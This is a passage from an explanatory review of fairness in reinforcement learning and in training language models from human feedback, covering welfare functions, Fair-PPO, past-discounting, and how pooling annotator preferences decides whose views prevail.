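The most direct remedy is to make each agent's return so far part of the state. If z is the list of returns so far and W is the welfare function, the reward for a step is the change W(z after the step) − W(z before it). These changes add up to the welfare of the final returns minus a constant, so the Bellman equation holds again. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such an enlarged problem is equivalent to the original one. The method optimises the expected welfare of the final returns, so in the earlier example it would select the safe policy.

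The enlarged state gives a learning algorithm much more to learn, because it has to work out what to do for many combinations of past returns. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, reduces the experience needed. After each real step, it calculates what the reward would have been if the past returns had been different, and learns from those imagined cases too.

One test was a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers, who aren't always at the counter. Over 100 steps, FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods with memory. It also did best in a lending simulation that compared the number of loans to two groups. The shortcut requires the designer to know how past returns affect the reward, which is usually easy because the designer wrote the welfare function.

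### Optimising over visit frequencies

A designer who cares about expected returns can instead optimise how often the policy takes each action in each state. Let q(s, a) be that frequency, counted separately for each step of the episode. Each agent's expected return is then a plain weighted sum:

Vᵢ = Σ rᵢ(s, a) × q(s, a)

The possible frequencies also satisfy linear constraints, since an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives. The problem is therefore to maximise a concave function, such as the sum of logarithms, under linear constraints, and standard software can solve it efficiently. In state s, the policy should then choose action a with probability q(s, a) divided by the total frequency of all actions in s.

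In the one-decision example, the sum of logs is highest when (9, 1) and (1, 9) each have a frequency of 0.5 and (4, 4) has a frequency of 0, which is the toss. Adding past returns to the state and optimising over frequencies can therefore lead to different policies for the same welfare function, because the first method applies the function to realised returns and the second applies it to expected returns.

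Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an argument for using the Nash product in this setting. They assume the Pareto condition, anonymity and continuity, plus an axiom under which the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each agent's expected returns under the two. They prove that, if every state has at least four actions, any welfare function that meets these four axioms ranks policies by the Nash product. The result depends mainly on the ratio axiom, which makes the ranking independent of each agent's reward scale and takes the zero point as given. A designer who thinks the absolute size of returns matters has reason to reject the axiom.

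Mandal and Gan also prove that maximising the Nash product gives each of n agents at least 1/n of what it would get under maximin. In the running example, B gets 5 under policy 4, the maximin choice, so it must get at least 2.5 under the policy with the largest Nash product. That is policy 2, under which B gets 3.6.

Their other results concern an environment that the algorithm has to learn about during training. They measure regret, the total shortfall in welfare over all training episodes compared with the best fair policy. For maximin, the generalised Gini function and the Nash product, their algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards 0. For the Nash product, however, they prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

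*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, avoids this exponential growth by measuring welfare as a sum of logarithms. The two bounds don't conflict, because they measure the shortfall in different units. If ten agents each have a return of 5, the product of their returns is about 9.8 million. Lowering every return by 1% lowers the product by about 930,000 but the sum of logarithms by only 0.10. Much of the exponential growth therefore comes from Mandal and Gan's choice of units, and it doesn't show that people should avoid the Nash product in large groups.

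Ju and colleagues prove a square-root bound for the whole α-fair family. The bound includes a factor of 1/ε^α, where ε is the smallest return that any agent can have. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 10 at α = 1 and 100 at α = 2, so the guarantee weakens as priority for the worse-off increases. (Ju and colleagues write that the factor falls as α rises, but this is true only if ε is above 1.) They also assume that every agent gets a positive reward at every step, which excludes simple turn-taking unless the designer adds a constant to the rewards.

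Ju and colleagues give a version for when new experiments are impossible. It learns from existing records and underestimates rewards where records are few. It falls only slightly short of the best fair policy if the records cover the situations that policy would encounter. Both versions need a central controller and few enough states to list.

### Weighting each agent's advantage

Larger problems need a policy gradient, which improves the policy in small steps without solving for every frequency. An action's advantage for an agent is how much better it is for that agent than the policy's average action in that state. The algorithm weights the agents' advantages as before, by the slopes of the welfare function at their expected returns, and adds them up.

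Suppose the expected returns are 8 for A and 2 for B, and an action has an advantage of 1 for A and −0.5 for B. The action would raise the total by 0.5. But if the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, the advantages are weighted by the logarithm's slopes, which are 1/8 for A and 1/2 for B. The weighted advantage is 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, so training makes the action less likely.

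The algorithm has to estimate the slopes from sample episodes. Ju and colleagues call their gradient estimate unbiased, but dividing by an average of a few samples generally biases it. If A's return is 9 or 1 with equal probability, the correct slope is 1/5 = 0.2. An estimate from a single episode is 1/9 or 1, which averages 0.56. The bias shrinks as the algorithm uses more episodes for each update.

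Later research has extended this approach to agents that learn separately, such as α-fair agents in Harvest and Cleanup (2026). These methods also favour fair chances over fair results, because the slopes depend on expected returns.

### Fair-PPO and the gap between groups

La Malfa and colleagues combine past and future in a single penalty. Their method, Fair-PPO, modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update. It compares a group of agents that have a sensitive attribute, such as impaired mobility, with a group that doesn't. The penalty is

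α × |gap in average total reward over the last episode| + β × |gap in average expected future reward|

The weight α is unrelated to α-fairness. If the groups' past averages are 10 and 6 and their expected averages are 5 and 4, then α = β = 0.5 gives a penalty of 2.5.

Because the formula takes the two absolute values separately, a future lead can't cancel a past deficit. A group that is 4 behind needs to gain 4 more than the other to catch up, but the second term penalises that difference. The formula also doesn't specify how the past gap affects training. Rewards from a finished episode are constants, so they disappear when an algorithm differentiates the objective as printed. The past gap has to enter the training in some other way, for example through the advantages.

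La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in two environments. In Allelopathic Harvest, one team of agents prefers red berries and another prefers blue, and berries of each colour grow faster when there are more bushes of that colour. Half of each team can move only every other turn. In HospitalSim, 300 patients arrive each day, and three learning agents choose their wards, send nurses or robots to help them move, and reassign doctors. The two groups are patients with and without impaired mobility.

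The next table shows the hospital results. FEN is Jiang and Lu's method, and SOTO is Zimmer and colleagues' method, which uses self-oriented and team-oriented policies.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
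| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |

Fair-PPO had the smallest gap, but it would be hard to recommend for this hospital because it treated fewer than a third as many patients as SOTO. With another setting, its gap was slightly larger than ordinary PPO's. In a separate comparison by patient priority, PPO without any penalty treated only 63.9 patients a day, so the drop from 105.9 to 68.7 may partly reflect variation between training runs.

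In Allelopathic Harvest, Fair-PPO had a smaller gap than PPO and performed about as well as SOTO. FEN had the smallest gap but much lower average rewards and a worse Gini coefficient, because its agents ate the berries until the supply ran out. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Fair-PPO's fairness reduces efficiency without making rewards less equal across the whole population.

An earlier version of the paper reports that the setting with the smallest gap, α = 0 and β = 0.25, lowered rewards by 56% for agents with normal mobility and by 53% for slow agents. This is a clear case of levelling down, because even the slow agents, which the penalty should help, lost more than half of their rewards. La Malfa and colleagues describe the result as a shared sacrifice.

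The similar losses may also explain the result for the Gini coefficient. If average rewards fall from (10, 6) to (5, 3), the gap halves but the Gini coefficient stays at 0.125. In the best settings, the gap fell by up to 50–60%, which is close to the fall in rewards, so much of the reduction in the gap may have come from making all rewards smaller. Neither α nor β alone showed a clear trend, so the experiments don't establish whether correcting past gaps or preventing future ones works better.

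### How much of the past to count

A designer who keeps a record of past returns has to decide how quickly old rewards should fade. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) uses a record like Hughes and colleagues' smoothed reward, with a single fading factor γₚ. The record covers only the current step when γₚ = 0 and every step so far, without fading, when γₚ = 1.

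A short memory penalises turn-taking, especially when turns are long. Suppose two agents alternate turns of m steps, and at each step the agent whose turn it is receives 1 and the other receives nothing. The gap between their records at the end of each turn then settles at (1 − γₚᵐ)/(1 + γₚᵐ) of their combined record.

| γₚ | Steps until a reward's weight halves | Gap with turns of 1 step | Gap with turns of 50 steps |
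|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.05% | 2.5% |

With γₚ = 0.9, agents that swap roles every 50 steps look almost as unequal as if one of them received everything. In a task like Cleanup, where walking between the river and the apples takes time, such a penalty could discourage long shifts even if they are the most efficient way to share the work.

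A fairness rule that counts the distant past can put a newcomer first for a long time. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, Alice is the only participant for ten steps and Bob then joins. If each step brings one unit and maximin decides who gets it, Bob gets the next ten units when all past units count in full. If Alice had been alone for 1,000 steps, Bob would get the next 1,000, although she took nothing from him. If past units are discounted with γₚ = 0.9, Bob gets the next five units in the first case and only the next seven in the second.

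Complete records of past rewards can also make learning harder. If each reward is at most 1 and a program rounds records to whole numbers, a 1,000-step task needs about 1,000 values per agent, or a million combinations for two agents. Discounting past rewards with γₚ = 0.99 keeps each record from exceeding 100, so about 10,000 combinations are enough for a task of any length.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with a central program that distributed two items per step among ten agents, two of which consistently valued the items highly. With complete records, the program learned to divide the items fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than a program without memory. With fading records, it kept inequality low at every episode length. A factor of 0.9 was enough for the Nash product, but maximin needed 0.99 because the maximin score changes only when the worst-off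 agent's record does.

The failure at 10,000 steps doesn't prove that complete records are unworkable. Every program trained for one million steps, so it had only 100 episodes to learn from when each lasted 10,000 steps, compared with 10,000 episodes when each lasted 100. Very large inputs can also disrupt a neural network, and rescaling the records might have helped.

The right way to keep track of past returns also depends on how the debt arose, which the returns alone don't show. If Alice was alone because Bob hadn't arrived, the designer could start Bob's record at the same level as hers, so that neither owed the other anything. But if she had kept Bob away from the items, a fading record would let her escape most of the debt by waiting.

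## Fairness rules in the training of language models

No score measures how good a language model's answer is for each person who reads it, so developers have no record of past returns to use. Instead, they ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward function to their choices. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produces a single reward function for people who disagree. Fitting the function therefore determines whose preferences prevail, often without anyone having chosen a rule for deciding this.

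### From choices to a single reward

Annotators, the people who do the comparing, see a prompt and two answers and pick one. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each answer y a reward r(y) and takes the probability that an annotator prefers y to z to be

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

If two answers have equal rewards, annotators choose each one half the time. If one answer's reward is 1.1 higher, they choose it 75% of the time. Developers adjust the reward function to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

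Annotators might choose response y over response z 75% of the time because they all slightly prefer y and sometimes pick z by mistake, or because 75 in 100 firmly prefer y and the other 25 firmly prefer z. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that RLHF treats the disagreement as noise around a shared opinion in both cases. If the disagreement is real, fitting the reward function is a social choice problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the fitted reward function doesn't represent a neutral human preference, because it depends on how developers sample the comparisons and which loss function they use.

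### How much a decisive person counts

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) gives each person their own utility u for each answer and replaces the reward gap in the choice formula with β × (u(y) − u(z)), where β describes how consistently people choose. Choices depend only on this product, so we can't tell from the data whether a person cares a great deal or chooses carefully. For example, someone with β = 1 and a utility gap of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and so does someone with β = 2 and a gap of 1.

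Pooling annotators' comparisons gives more weight to annotators who choose more consistently. If half the annotators pick response y over response z 95% of the time and the other half pick z 60% of the time, y wins 67.5% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though equal numbers of annotators prefer each response.

But each person's influence is limited, because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. Suppose 70 people gain 1 from y compared with z, while 30 people lose 10. On average, y is worse by 2.3. With β = 1, the 70 pick y 73% of the time and the 30 almost never do, so y wins 51% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. Decisive people count for more than hesitant ones here, but for much less than they would if the developers could add up everyone's utilities. The example is adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025).

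For one common statistical model of the data, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled fit multiplies each person's utilities by the average variance of that person's choices, which is small for decisive people. They conclude that the most decisive people's influence vanishes, but their formula implies that it levels off at a constant, because the utilities grow about as fast as the variance shrinks.

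Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss so that it depends only on whether the reward ranks each pair the way the annotator did. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, this recovers the ranking by average utility. In a test with simulated users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help the 30 people in the example, whose utilities are far from symmetric, because y wins 51% of the comparisons and so the sign estimator also ranks y first.

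### Putting people on one scale

Developers can instead rescale each person's reward before combining the rewards. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) does this for a program that allocates donor hearts rather than a language model. Each participant answers about 40 questions that compare overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list against survival after surgery. An algorithm infers how much weight the participant gives each aim and can scale the weights to add up to 1.

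The algorithm can scale each person's weights so that they add up to 1 or so that their squares do. Both scales describe the same preferences for one person, but they give different results when a designer adds up several people's weights. Suppose one participant cares only about the first of two aims and another cares about both equally. If the weights add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the first aim gets three times the total weight of the second. If the squares add up to 1, the weights are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and the first aim gets 2.4 times the total weight of the second.

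*PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators use a narrow part of a 0–100 rating scale while others spread their ratings widely, so a model trained on the pooled ratings fits an average rater who matches no actual person. Calibrating each rater separately corrects for these scoring habits, but it can also erase real differences in how much people care. Someone whose ratings all fall between 40 and 60 may be using the scale cautiously or may care little which answer wins.

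*DARC* (2026) applies variance normalisation to several reward models instead of people. It normalises the scores for each prompt separately, so with two answers, a model that scores them 0.50 and 0.51 counts as much as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1. If the scores came from people, this would hide who had something at stake. Normalising each decision separately has the same drawback.

### Sixty people against forty

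Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers in the order a, b, c, and 40 rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to both b and c. The developers compare every pair equally often and fit a single reward function to the results.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 60% | 42% |
| a and c | 60% | 78% |
| b and c | 100% | 82% |

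No set of rewards can match all three shares. The best fit matches each answer's average win rate, which is 60% for a, 70% for b and 20% for c. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c, so b ranks first.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a pooled fit always ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, if the data are unlimited and each answer can have any reward. With three answers, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0, so a gets 120 points, b gets 140 and c gets 40.

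One argument for b is that nobody ranks it last. If each person's worst answer counts as 0 and their best as 1, b has the largest total whenever the 60 people value it above 1/3. The Borda count in effect sets that value at 1/2. If the 60 find b barely better than c, a has the largest total, even though their rankings would be the same.

Without c, answer a would win by 60 to 40, even though everyone thinks c is worse than b. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) concludes from Arrow's theorem that any method that uses only rankings, and gives nobody the power to dictate or veto, must let the ranking of two answers depend partly on other answers. The paper argues that developers should therefore use social choice theory to choose a method deliberately.

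This dependence is a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of one answer. If the candidates include four equally good wordings of answer a, each wording has a higher average win rate than answer b, and answer a moves into first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, so that the four wordings count roughly as one. To use it, developers have to decide when two answers count as close.

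The way developers prepare the data can also change which answer ranks first. Some replace the split of votes on each pair of answers with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward then ranks answers by the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each answer wins. Answer a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none, so a ranks first.

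Small gaps in reward also become large differences in behaviour. Suppose the language model initially gives all three answers equally often. With moderate optimisation, it gives answer b 51% of the time and answer a 38%. If the reward counts ten times as much relative to the penalty for drifting from its initial behaviour, the model gives answer b 95% of the time, and the 60 people who wanted answer a almost never get it.

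### Giving each view its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should give each answer with a probability that matches the share of people who rank it first. If 60% of people rank answer a first and 40% rank answer b first, the model gives a 60% of the time and b 40%. This is equivalent to choosing a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer. The rule prevents a 50.1% majority from getting its favourite answer every time, which strong optimisation of a pooled reward would allow.

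Pairwise comparisons don't always determine what share of people favours each answer. If half the people rank the answers a, b, c and half c, b, a, every comparison is tied. The same happens if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b, but a is the favourite of half the people in the first case and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out every set of shares that fits the data and choose probabilities that suit all of them as well as possible. In the case of 60 and 40 people, only one set fits. Nobody prefers c to b, so c is nobody's favourite, and the 60% who prefer a to b must rank a first.

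Proportional probabilities also reduce the benefit of lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators can gain from misreporting their preferences when developers pool them. If the 60 people falsely rank b last, a wins with 120 Borda points, against 100 for c and 80 for b. Choosing a random person's favourite removes this incentive, because second and third places have no effect.

Under this rule, the model never gives a compromise answer that is everyone's second choice, even if they all like it almost as much as their first. Kim and colleagues' method lets the developer move gradually from proportional probabilities towards always giving an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, but that doesn't help a compromise that loses those majority comparisons.

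### When the reward ignores a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each answer's reward can vary freely. A real reward model must score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features that many answers share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, 2024) found that such a model can violate unanimity, a form of the Pareto condition. The fitted reward may rank z above y even if everyone prefers y.

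Suppose the reward depends only on length, and answers a, b and c have 100, 120 and 400 words. Eighty annotators rank them c, a, b and twenty rank them a, b, c. Everyone prefers a to b, but the fitted reward increases with length and therefore puts b above a. This happens because ranking c above the other two, as 80% of annotators do, improves the fit much more than ordering a and b correctly.

Ge and colleagues proved the failure for rewards that are linear functions of the features, under Bradley–Terry and many other loss functions, and proposed a linear rule, based on Copeland's, that respects unanimity. But a better rule can't always overcome poor features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that a desirable ranking may not correspond to any linear function of the features, or even any polynomial. In the example, no linear function of length gives the order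 c, a, b. The paper also studies what is lost by imposing the axioms anyway, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) examines the axioms when the distances between answers can be measured.

### The welfare lost by pooling

Gölz and colleagues measure how far a method can fall short of the highest average utility. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and define distortion as the highest possible average utility divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

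(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5, this is about 2.5. A population like the one in their proof shows why. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer, while 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. With β = 5, every comparison between a and another answer comes out almost exactly even, even though a has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other answer.

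A pooled fit can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the pooled fit's distortion can reach roughly β and never exceeds the square of the limit (for β = 5, the square is 6.4). With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit with or without the penalty. It trains the language model so that no other model's answers would win more than half of the comparisons against its own. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash product.

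These are worst cases, and they concern only the average. In the 60–40 example, option a beats both alternatives, so Nash learning would always output a, leaving 40 people with their last choice.

Designers who want to favour the worse-off are more limited by the data they collect. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different kinds of preferences, under certain assumptions about how they vary. Developers can't do this if they discard the record of who made which comparison.

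### Maximin over groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues apply maximin to groups of annotators. Their algorithm fits one reward model per group, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, and refits the models until the assignments stop changing. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to raise that group's reward, again with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *MPO* (2025) points out that a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same objective if the weights are always those that make the sum smallest.

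The case for separate reward models is strongest when one group is small. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences, then tested how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, it was right 67% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. When the first group was ten times larger, it was right 72% of the time for that group and 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than chance.

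They also trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They measured how often the trained model's answers to 50 prompts beat the original model's, with GPT-4 judging by each group's standards.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

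The algorithm learned its clusters from equally large groups, so the second row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the second group gained 8 points, or about four prompts, and the first group lost nothing, which suggests that the two sets of preferences were easy to reconcile. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones, and the maximin model learned to write reviews that were both positive and short. Neither test shows what happens when one group can gain only if another loses.

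Comparing the groups' rewards also requires a common zero point. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst-off. Neither of the two algorithms Chakraborty and colleagues published includes a step to set the zero point. Range normalisation would set one, but it would have the same problems here as elsewhere.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, which transforms scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness so that improving a very low score counts for more than improving a satisfactory one. The formula resembles a welfare function that favours the worse-off, but it gives priority to low-scoring criteria instead of badly off people, so the moral argument for priority doesn't apply.

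### Who the groups are, and how much they count

Maximin can protect only the groups the algorithm finds. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of groups to two in advance. If there are three, the smallest may end up in a cluster with people who have different preferences, and a good average for the cluster can hide the smallest group's losses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This slightly helps most users and badly hurts the students who need the grant. A developer who doesn't record income may never discover that this group exists.

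Some methods avoid fixed groups. Kim and colleagues propose a rule that needs no group labels, although it divides people only by their favourite answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a set of reward models that together reproduce the observed disagreement without first sorting people into clusters. Neither method can identify who needs an answer most, because a student who depends on the grant and one who is mildly curious about it can make the same choices.

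Critics also object that maximin gives a tiny group as much power as a large one. The next table compares the rules when 60 people rank three answers in the order a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a, and when the groups have 99 people and 1 person instead. The results for the Nash product and maximin assume that everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0, and that the language model can vary its answers freely.

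| Rule | 60 and 40 people | 99 people and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority contests | Always a | Always a |
| Pooled fit, strongly optimised | Always b | Always a |
| Population-proportional | a 60%, b 40% | a 99%, b 1% |
| Nash product over people | a 20%, b 80% | a 98%, b 2% |
| Maximin over groups | a 33%, b 67% | a 33%, b 67% |

Under maximin, one dissenter gets their favourite answer two-thirds of the time. This might be right if the dissenter were the only student who needed the grant, but absurd if they only preferred a different tone. Maximizing the Nash product also protects the minority, but protects it less as the minority gets smaller.

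Kim and colleagues instead limit what a group can gain by misreporting. The probability of the group's favourite answer may not exceed γ₁ times its share of the population plus γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the limit is 20.8% when γ₁ = 0.8 and 1% when γ₁ = 1. Because the limit depends on size and not on need, it is the same for a small group with an urgent need as for any other group of that size.

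### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

All these rules assume that annotators have stable preferences and that satisfying them is worthwhile. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses annotators' inconsistency to test whether their stated preferences are valid. An annotator whose judgements are inconsistent may have no settled preference to satisfy. Pooling already gives such annotators less influence. This is reasonable if they are inconsistent because they are indifferent, but not if they are seriously weighing a hard question.

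People may also have firm preferences about the wrong question. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking which of two patients should get a heart confuses the means with the ends, so they ask people about overall results and let a program find a policy that achieves them. Measured by the participants' combined utilities, the current American policy achieved 66% of the best result possible in hindsight, and the program's policy achieved 95%. Because the program was trained on the same utilities used to judge it, the improvement shows that it can find a policy that serves those aims, but doesn't show whether the aims are right.

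Developers can instead ask people for general principles and train the language model to follow them. Halpern and colleagues reply that the same problem arises, since people also disagree about principles and someone has to resolve conflicts between them.

### Social rewards written by hand

A designer can also write the reward directly, as researchers do for agents in Coins or Cleanup. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used two kinds of moral reward to train a language model to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward penalises the agent for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round. Training with these rewards could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the strategies it learned carried over to other simple games.

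The sum ignores how payoffs are divided between the players. With the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), it is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when one player exploits the other and 2 for mutual defection. A utilitarian agent therefore does best by cooperating in every round, even against a player who always defects, although it then gets 0 and the other player gets 4. An agent with the Fehr–Schmidt utility would defect against that player, and it would cooperate with a cooperator if its guilt weight were above 0.25.

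Unlike the other two rewards, the deontological reward depends on the other player's previous move. Suppose B defected in the last round and cooperates in this one, while A defects. A gets 4 and B gets 0. Guilt lowers A's utility because of this gap, but the deontological penalty doesn't apply, because B defected in the last round. If B had cooperated in both rounds, the gap would be the same and the penalty would apply.
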